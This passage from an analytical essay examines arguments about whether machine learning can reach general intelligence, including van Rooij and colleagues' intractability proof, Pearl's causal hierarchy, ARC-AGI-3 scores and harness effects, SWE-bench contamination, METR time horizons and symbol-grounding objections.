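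Their first reason is enough. By the same theorem, there is a network that takes the date of any lottery draw in the next ten years and outputs the winning numbers, but nobody can use the theorem to find it. Landgrebe and Smith also correctly conclude that networks' capacity to represent a solution is not what limits them, and their disagreement with supporters of AGI is about learning.

Another argument that AGI is possible comes from physics. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can compute anything that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This stronger claim is now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Ordinary computers cannot simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he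 introduced the idea of a universal quantum computer. The brain is a finite physical system, so by this principle a computer could simulate it and do whatever it does.

Landgrebe and Smith do not respond by claiming that the mind is non-physical, since they are materialists. They make three objections:

1. The principle is a conjecture about physics that nobody has proved.
2. A simulation needs the brain's exact equations and starting state. That means describing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with, and nobody can measure all this.
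3. A perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system, so it would not predict what happens in an open environment.

The first two objections are strong ones against copying a brain particle by particle. The third sets the wrong standard, because a real brain is also a single system on a single path and cannot predict an open environment either. If a simulated brain responded to events as well as the original did, it would have general intelligence by any definition based on what people can do.

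The second objection also weakens Landgrebe and Smith's own thesis. They say that a complex system's behaviour may be computable once its model is known, but that nobody can obtain the model. This is a claim about what scientists can measure and discover. It could be true, but it does not establish a mathematical impossibility.

The argument also assumes that producing intelligent behaviour requires a model of the system that produces it in people. Landgrebe and Smith point out that intoxication or disease in part of the brain can disrupt its functioning, and conclude that intelligence needs the whole system. But this only shows that a brain needs its own parts. An electric car runs without a fuel pump, even though a petrol car stops when its pump fails. Chess programs have beaten the best human players without any model of those players' brains. General intelligence may be different, but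 Landgrebe and Smith would need to explain why.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation. They claim to prove that nobody can build a human-like mind by training a machine on data in any realistic amount of time, even with perfect data and any learning method, including ones that do not exist yet.

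The engineer can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. A situation is a string of n binary digits. For each situation, some set Bₛ of behaviours counts as human-like, out of the set B of all possible behaviours. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, that satisfies:

Pr[ A(s) ∈ Bₛ ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

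The standard is deliberately low. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to beat that by a small margin ε(n). The engineer only has to find such a program with some probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some constant d. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

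Their theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no learning method can solve it in polynomial time for every distribution D that a computer can sample efficiently. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while exponential growth of 2ⁿ gives about 10³⁰. The theorem assumes that randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in a large class called NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

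The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. A solver receives examples, each with a yes-or-no answer, is promised that one of two cases holds, and must work out which. Either some efficient program of size at most k gets every answer right, or no program of that size is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. When n is 10,000 and c is one half, that limit is only 1/2¹⁰⁰ better than chance.

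Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly:

1. Treat the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as situations and behaviours, and give them to the learning method.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program that scores best.
4. If that program does clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

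The learning method will probably find a program that does better than chance if a perfect program exists, and it cannot find one otherwise. The procedure would therefore give the right answer with high probability, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So a fast method for AI-by-Learning cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like in casual tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the conclusion to individual abilities such as language and perception.

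Guerzhoy accepts that the proof works for arbitrary distributions, but points out that human behaviour is not an arbitrary distribution. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D stands for what people do in different situations, but their proof requires the learning method to succeed for any D, including the artificial examples in Perfect-vs-Chance. A method could fail on those and still learn human behaviour very well. For instance, a model of human chess moves can rely on people nearly always following the rules.

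He shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. None of the mathematics changes, so the same proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those pictures. Yet neural networks have been doing this since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to separate bright images from dark ones.

Guerzhoy's objection is decisive against the claim about AGI. A class of problems can be hard in general and still contain many easy ones. For example, a fast method exists for the true-or-false problems that SAT solvers handle when each condition involves at most two variables. Van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that learning human behaviour is one of the hard cases, but their proof contains nothing specific to people.

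The proof restricts D to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. This may not bring D much closer to what a brain could produce, because it still allows distributions based on cryptographic functions, which programmers design so that nobody can work back from outputs to inputs. Having to cope with every allowed distribution also undermines the claim that the proof gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because it makes the engineer's job harder than in real life, even though perfect data makes it easier.

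A better proof might start from the fact that people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper. For example, someone could compute a cryptographic function by hand, and a learner that saw only the inputs and outputs might never discover the rule. Guerzhoy replies that the learner might also see the person's working or a published program for the function, and either could make the task much easier. If the person used a secret key that never appeared in the data, the learner would fail, but so would another person.

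Any repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others. No method is best on every possible problem, but convolutional networks learn to recognise pictures relatively easily because their design suits the structure of natural images. Perhaps nobody will find an equally suitable bias for general intelligence, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof that finding one is impossible.

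Human evolution also counts against the broader claim in van Rooij and colleagues' abstract that creating systems with human-level cognition is intrinsically intractable. Guerzhoy argues that if producing beings with human-level language really is intractable, then either something computer scientists believe about hard problems is wrong, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. A simpler explanation is that producing such beings was never one of the hard cases. Evolution does not contradict the theorem itself, because it did not learn from examples of human behaviour.

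Their criticism of companies that call AGI inevitable does not depend on the theorem. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and a run of improving results cannot prove it.

### What observation cannot reveal

Pearl set out his case in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning with Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). He argued that intelligence requires reasoning about interventions, and that systems which only find patterns in data cannot do this. He divides questions into three levels:

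1. Observation: how often do people who take a drug recover? This is P(recovery | drug).
2. Intervention: how often would people recover if doctors gave everyone the drug? This is P(recovery | do(drug)).
3. Counterfactuals: would a patient who took the drug and recovered have recovered without it?

Data from one level usually cannot answer every question at the next. Suppose the records of 100 patients look like this:

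| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 40 | 10 |
| Did not take the drug | 10 | 40 |

Among patients who took the drug, 80% recovered, compared with 20% of those who didn't. One explanation is that the drug works and patients chose at random whether to take it. In that case, 80% would recover if everyone took it.

Another explanation is that the drug does nothing. Half of the patients have a mild illness and always recover, while the other half have a severe illness and never do. If 80% of the mild cases take the drug but only 20% of the severe cases do, the records will be the same as before. But now if everyone took the drug, only 50% would recover.

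A million more records with the same proportions would not show whether 80% or 50% is correct, but a trial that assigned the drug at random would. If the drug works, the trial would find recovery rates of 80% with the drug and 20% without it. If the drug does nothing, the rate would be 50% in both groups.

Even a perfect trial leaves some counterfactual questions open. If 80% of patients recover with the drug and 20% without it, the share of recovered drug-takers who would have recovered anyway could be anywhere from 0% to 25%. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues later proved a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem. In almost all causal models, some questions about interventions can't be answered even with perfect knowledge of what happens without interference, and some counterfactual questions can't be answered even with perfect knowledge of interventions.

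This theorem is sound, but it limits what anyone can learn from a certain kind of data. An epidemiologist with only the table above would face the same limit. Whether it limits machine learning depends on what the machine can learn from. Guerzhoy notes that Pearl gives no reason to think neural networks cannot represent the necessary causal knowledge, and so treats Pearl's argument as another one about learning.

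Language models learn from the results of interventions as well as from passive observations. Their training text includes reports of randomised trials, in which researchers intervened and recorded what happened, and many ordinary accounts of people trying something and seeing the result. A model trained on a report of a trial of the drug can answer the question that the table leaves open.

Text also contains the assumptions that people use to draw causal conclusions without an experiment. If the records showed how severe each illness was, a doctor could compare mild cases with mild and severe with severe, and find that the drug made no difference. This works only if no unrecorded factor affects both the choice to take the drug and the chance of recovery. Pearl's work sets out when such comparisons are valid, and a language model can read that too. Reading about causal methods does not ensure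 that a model will apply them correctly to a new problem, but the theorem does not show that it can't.

Models can also run experiments. When a coding agent changes one line of a program and reruns the tests, it intervenes and observes the effect. Reinforcement learning works similarly, because the system's actions help determine what it sees next. Experiments on medicines or economies are much slower and riskier than those on code, so machines may learn about cause and effect much faster in some fields than in others.

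### If the premises are true

If human affairs had no lasting patterns, Landgrebe and Smith would be right that no amount of past data could prepare a machine to deal with them. To reach their conclusion about AGI, they would also have to show that people deal with human affairs in a way that no computer could carry out or approximate.

Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that, if the standard assumptions about hard problems are correct, no fast method can learn every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. General intelligence does not require this ability, since people do not have it either.

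Pearl's argument applies in full to a system that has only passive observations and no causal assumptions. Such a system cannot answer some questions about interventions from its data, however much it has. This is a good reason to give machines reports of experiments and let them run their own, and developers already do both when they train and use these systems.

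## What do test scores show about general ability?

No one has proved that machine learning can or cannot reach general intelligence, so both sides argue from what current systems can do. AI companies publish rising test scores as signs of progress. Critics reply that a score may reflect practice, leaked answers or faulty questions.

### Measuring how quickly a system learns

A high score at one task shows skill, but enough practice can produce skill without much intelligence. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself will beat nearly everyone, and this tells us nothing about how quickly it could learn bridge. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, therefore proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that researchers should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure is:

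intelligence = average over many tasks of [ skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it sees while learning the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test differs from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after a million, the first ranks far higher.

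Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that could do certain tasks. No general procedure can find those lengths, so nobody can calculate the measure exactly for a real system. As a practical substitute, he created a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI. ARC Prize, a non-profit he founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, runs the tests.

The puzzles are designed to require little prior knowledge or experience. Each has its own rule and only a few examples. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the second version, explains that the solver needs only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist. They require no language and no other facts about the world.

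### Three generations of puzzles

The first two versions of ARC-AGI use grids of up to 30 by 30 squares in ten colours. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, each showing a grid before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one ARC-AGI-1 task, some of the green lines on the grid form closed loops, and the rule is to colour the inside of every loop yellow.

ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules or give a shape a meaning that holds only in that puzzle. One public task has a key made of coloured shapes with different numbers of holes. The solver has to notice that the holes matter, then colour each grey shape to match the shape in the key with the same number of holes. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, ARC Prize tested more than 400 people in San Diego to make sure that at least some people could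 solve each task.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to move around to discover what each piece does and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, so a player who solves a game but wastes actions loses points.

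### The scores

When ARC-AGI-2 came out, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 0.0% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3%, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. The best score in May 2025 was 3.0%. By December, ARC Prize had verified 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a task, and 54% for a system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% on 9 July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

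Cheap systems did much worse. The best entry in a 2025 competition with strict limits on computing power scored 24% at $0.20 a task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. Every leading model scored below 1% at its release, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. These are the record scores that followed on ARC Prize's own test software:

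| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Astra's score of 62.7% suggests that it is probably no worse than a typical human player. OpenAI estimated from the records of ARC Prize's human testers that the average person scored 48% on the public games. The two figures are only roughly comparable because Astra's score comes from a different, hidden set of games.

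On the day of Astra's launch, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for the same model with different software around it. Later models have achieved similar scores. ARC Prize's November table lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These figures are not safe to compare with the 62.7%, because the table does not give the software used for each score and its entry for GPT-6 is the higher of the two scores.

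### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two used to produce Astra's scores. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses a long history so the model can keep using it.

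OpenAI had already measured the effect of these two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with both features on, while producing about a sixth as much text (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

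Memory seems to have been Astra's main problem too. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning turned off. In the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. It did better there with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), perhaps because a model that can't reason in private puts more of its working into its notes, which the harness keeps.

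The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defends its harness as a standard setup that keeps comparisons fair by leaving out any company's special settings. This is a good reason to use the Standard harness when comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between their Standard harness scores, which are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

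The Standard harness is less suitable for measuring what a learned system can do. A person would also play badly if they forgot their reasoning after every move and had only a notepad. The adapter preserves what the model has already worked out, but supplies no knowledge of the games, hand-written rules or search program.

The 99.9% score is therefore strong evidence for machine learning in the broad sense, where a model may use memory and tools. It is also evidence against the view that these games would require built-in symbolic reasoning. The closest available figure for machine learning in the strict sense, with nothing added to the model, is 62.7%, but the model still relied on saved notes to reach it. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to solve the games in the Standard harness.

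Other harnesses add much more. A small language model that wrote and ran Python code to play won an ARC Prize competition in June. A score from a system like this measures the model and its tools together, and ARC Prize's human testers had no such tools.

### Does a pass reveal the method?

Roitblat argues that no test of this kind can establish general intelligence. A generally intelligent system would pass, but a system might also pass for some other reason, so inferring general intelligence from a pass is the logical error called affirming the consequent. He describes how a machine could pass ARC-AGI without reasoning. Developers would generate every grid pattern that fits the permitted concepts, pay people to label each one with its rule, and train a model to repeat the labels.

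Nobody could do this for every grid, since 900 squares in ten colours allow 10⁹⁰⁰ of them. Roitblat assumes that people would find far fewer patterns sensible. Developers seem to have tried something similar on a smaller scale. In a Fast Company interview quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet described the companies' preparation for ARC-AGI-2 as "preemptive brute forcing", trying to guess every possible task in advance.

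Very different methods can also earn similar scores. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested a program that has no neural network and searches for short rules that reproduce the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, close to the scores of some of the prize-winning neural systems of 2025.

Roitblat is right that a pass proves nothing by itself, but evidence can support a conclusion without proving it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

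new odds = old odds × P(pass | general method) / P(pass | shortcut)

If a system using a general method would pass a test 90% of the time and one using a shortcut would pass 30% of the time, a pass triples the odds that the system uses the general method rather than the shortcut. If a better test cuts the shortcut's pass rate to 3%, a pass multiplies those odds by 30. Hidden games with no instructions improve tests in this way, because preparing an answer in advance is harder for a game than for a grid puzzle.

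ARC Prize also read the notes that Astra kept while playing and found objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation that the model had made up. When another harness let it run code, Astra wrote separate programs for the maze, the combat and the patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. A system that only repeated stored answers would not need these notes or programs, so the notes are good evidence that Astra works out how an unfamiliar game behaves.

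Test scores don't show how much Astra practiced beforehand. ARC Prize reports that Astra, with the adapter, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But a company can build thousands of practice games that resemble the public ones. In Chollet's formula, that practice would count as experience and lower the result, while ARC Prize counts only actions during the test. People also bring years of experience to a new game, though probably far less than a large model gets in training. Astra can clearly learn a new game in fewer moves than most people, but it may have needed far more preparation.

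Roitblat accepts that a general intelligence need not solve problems the way people do. A system's method therefore matters mainly because it determines what other problems the system can solve, which researchers can test by giving it more kinds of problems.

### Leaked answers and faulty questions

A model may also pass because it has seen the answers. Landgrebe and Smith use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, as one of their main examples. The model receives a description of a fault and changes the code, and the project's own tests check whether the repair worked. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on this benchmark. Its audit had found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions without looking them up, which suggests the solutions were in their training data.

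The audit also found faulty questions. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed to solve, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Some tests rejected repairs that worked. OpenAI had picked out the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, though people sometimes quote it that way. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full set, and there may be more among the problems OpenAI did not examine.

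A score on this benchmark may overstate a model's ability, because leaked answers raise scores, or understate it, because some tests reject correct work. If all 82 flawed problems rejected every correct repair, an honest solver could score at most 83.6%. A model that scored well above this would probably have learned what the faulty tests expected.

Landgrebe and Smith compare scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with roughly 23% for similar models on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that includes private code. They acknowledge that the newer tasks are longer and harder, which explains part of the difference. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect leaked answers. The score gap and the review are good reason to distrust old public tests, but they do not justify dismissing every score.

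Test designers can keep their questions secret. ARC Prize certifies scores on hidden sets of tasks, and an independent academic panel audits its procedure. Testing each puzzle on people also guards against faulty questions, since it shows that the puzzle can be solved.

Testers can also guard against memorisation by using material that did not exist when the model was trained. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ends. Memorised answers cannot explain that result, though one successful run is weak evidence of reliability.

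Unsolved problems are the strongest test, because nobody has an answer that could have leaked into the training data. The open problems that Paul Erdős left behind are one example. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving another, the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. In November 2026 the commentator thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a form that the proof checker Lean can process. A claim this big needs independent confirmation. If it is confirmed, it will be very hard to maintain that language models can only repeat what people have written. But it would still be a result in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and would be little evidence of ability on other kinds of human problems.

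Companies also choose which results to publish. Landgrebe and Smith cite research showing that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the best result. After Astra's launch, Fortune found that OpenAI had altered five figures in its announcement, according to The Next Web. One was the rate at which Astra makes things up, which OpenAI changed from 4.2% to 2% and then back. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Scores from independent testers such as ARC Prize avoid much of this problem.

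### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's measure of the longest tasks a model can complete comes closer to ordinary work. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results, which has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time the task takes an expert, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert 16 hours. The model itself may finish those tasks much sooner.

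The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, h. Setting P to 0.8 in the formula gives h divided by 4^(1/k). If k is 0.86, this is about a fifth of h, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of roughly 3.2 hours. The Mythos preview fits this pattern, with horizons of 3.1 hours at 80% and at least 16 hours at 50%. The 80% horizon is usually more useful for someone deciding whether to hand over work, though one in five tasks of that length still goes wrong.

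The 50% horizon rose about sixtyfold, from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%, a small change compared with the overall increase.

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Few of its tasks are long enough that the best models usually fail them, so a handful of results can change the estimate a great deal. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make because experts have to spend days on each one. Until METR has them, it cannot tell whether the horizon is still growing at the same rate.

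Even a very long horizon would not by itself establish general intelligence, because software tasks with clear tests of success cover only a small part of what people do.

### Has AGI arrived?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes that AI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Scores on puzzle games are poor evidence of that. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. The Next Web reported that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran a set of tasks weighted by economic value, Astra did worse than the model it replaced. Brockman's claim is therefore unproven by OpenAI's definition.

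The consultancy Forrester reached the same conclusion as Brockman with a much weaker definition. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defines the first stage of AGI as a system that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Astra may well meet this standard. But a system confined to one domain is not general in Simon and Newell's sense, and critics say these systems will always need close supervision.

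ARC Prize, whose test produced the most quoted evidence, says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they test only a small part of that ability, and ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

Chollet reviewed this statement before ARC Prize published it, so it is the best guide to his current view. It is noticeably more positive than his remarks of 2024, when he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing the industry into language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeated those remarks in October 2026 without mentioning the results that had made them out of date. ARC Prize now calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation.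 It also admits that it was wrong to expect that people would still need fewer actions than AI.

Gary Marcus disputed the claim within days of Astra's launch, the newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, had questioned the reasoning behind such claims in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She regards AI as an "alien intelligence" and wants to adapt the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, which, like AI, cannot explain how they reached an answer.

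Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. He failed when a psychologist had him questioned by people who did not know the answers, because he had been responding to slight movements that questioners made without realising. More sums from people who knew the answers would not have revealed this. Tests of AI need the same sort of control, in which researchers remove a possible shortcut and check whether the system can still do the task. Hidden games and unsolved problems remove the shortcut of memorised answers.

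Every test also gives the system another kind of help, because its scoring, if not its wording, defines what counts as success. Everyday requests are often vaguer. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and reported that most feedback on the model was negative. This is one commentator's assessment, not a controlled experiment, but a model could have this weakness even with a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. The weakness is close to what Roitblat means when he says that people still frame the problem.

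## Why might a model trained on text fail outside it?

A model receives programs, proofs and puzzle games as symbols, so a high score on them does not show that it could deal with a flooded kitchen. Yann LeCun doubts that a system trained on text ever could, though he does not object to machine learning itself. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss what language models lack, and LeCun says that machines will one day match people in every domain.

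Critics give three different reasons why text might be a poor teacher:

- Missing information: text leaves out too much of the world, such as how a wet glass slips in the hand.
- The wrong objective: predicting the next token rewards a model for matching what people write, and it might manage that without learning how the things they write about behave.
- No action: a system that only reads never sees the results of its own choices, so it cannot learn what causes what.

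These causes also have different remedies. A model that lacks information needs other kinds of data, one trained on the wrong objective needs a different training task, and one that has learned without acting needs a chance to try things out.

### The bytes that reach a child's eyes

LeCun's best-known argument compares a language model's training text with what a four-year-old has seen. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he put the text at 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each. He assumed that the child had been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second:

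Text: 10¹³ × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

Sight: 16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

On these figures, the child has received about 58 times as much data as the model. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces a written version of the argument, in which the 20 megabytes comes from two eyes with a million nerve fibres each, and every fibre carries 10 bytes a second.

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are rough guesses, and LeCun had changed them by 2026. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now estimates that all the text on the internet and the child's visual input are each about 10¹⁴ bytes, so the child is no longer ahead, despite the headline. The child's total falls to 10¹⁴ bytes if the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second instead of 20.

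Bytes are also a poor measure of information. An hour of uncompressed high-definition video of a blank wall takes up about 560 gigabytes and teaches the viewer almost nothing, while a page on Newton's laws takes up about 3 kilobytes. Fridman made a similar objection in the interview, saying that language is already highly compressed. In his written version, LeCun accepts that video is more redundant but replies that a system needs redundancy to learn by prediction. This is reasonable, since a child learns that dropped things fall by seeing it happen again and again. But the argument then depends on what the data contain, and the byte counts add very little to it.

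Comparing word counts supports LeCun's argument better. Frank (2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words. LeCun's 10¹³ tokens come to roughly 7.5 trillion words, or 125,000 times as many. Children clearly have some advantage over language models. It might be sight and touch, conversation with adults, or evolved abilities, but we can't determine which from word counts.

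Sight alone does not explain the advantage, because people born blind receive almost none of the bytes in LeCun's calculation yet reason normally. In *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups made similar judgements about which kinds of object tend to share a colour, even for invented objects, and gave similar reasons.

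Evidence from people who lack a sense counts against the need for any one sense, but it does not show that text is sufficient. Blind people still touch, hear and move around. As the philosopher Chalmers (2024) points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, even Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had touch, smell and taste, and she was not deaf or blind from birth. He knows of no one who has lived without any working senses, and nobody can run the experiment that would test whether thought needs any senses at all.

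### A dictionary in a language nobody taught you

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made the philosophical version of the missing-information argument in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He described someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more Chinese characters. Harnad concluded that at least some symbols must get their meaning from a connection to the world.

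In his solution, a system first learns to sort what it perceives into categories and attaches names to some of them. It can then learn other words by combining these names. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise one when they see it.

A system might not need many of these starting points. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2016), which Harnad co-wrote, reports that the smallest sets of words that can define all the others in a dictionary contain about 1% of its words. So if Harnad is right, a model that learned a fairly small vocabulary from images or touch could in principle learn the rest from text.

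*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad originally aimed his argument at symbolic AI. Language models are neural networks, but they too are trained on words for things they have never perceived. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad says that ChatGPT lacks "direct sensorimotor grounding", but he is surprised by how much it can do without it.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

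In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) turned this problem into a prediction about language models. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A.

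One day the octopus cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It manages small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, so it falls back on something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would fail to help.

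Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is what a speaker might intend to convey with it. Understanding is working out i from e. If a model is trained only on text, its training data contains many examples of e but none of i, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation between them, however much text it has.

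That conclusion does not follow from the definition. Scientists often infer unobservable causes from their effects, and people's intentions strongly affect what they write. A text-only learner might fail to recover every intention, but Bender and Koller would need to show how much the text leaves undetermined.

Bender and Koller's prediction about behaviour has also held up poorly. They gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot gives practical advice. A model that learns general patterns can answer messages it has never seen, so it doesn't need to memorise infinitely many replies. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would have to, because people always have new things to say.

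The octopus also learns from much less than a real model does. It hears two people chat, while a language model trains on survival guides, engineering manuals and computer code with its results. Bender and Koller accept that pairing programs with their inputs and outputs in a dataset provides some grounding. By that standard, ordinary web text provides some too, so their argument applies only to text without such grounding, which is not what developers use.

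The octopus still could not pick a coconut out of a pile of objects, and neither could a text-only model. It is less clear whether this stops the model from referring to coconuts. Chalmers argues that words supply a link. People who met Barack Obama wrote about him, others repeated what they wrote, and a reader at the end of this chain can think about Obama without having met him. *Understanding AI* (2024) treats grounding as a matter of degree and concludes that language models have an elementary form of it. If so, it is more useful to ask what a model can do with a word than whether it "really" understands the word.

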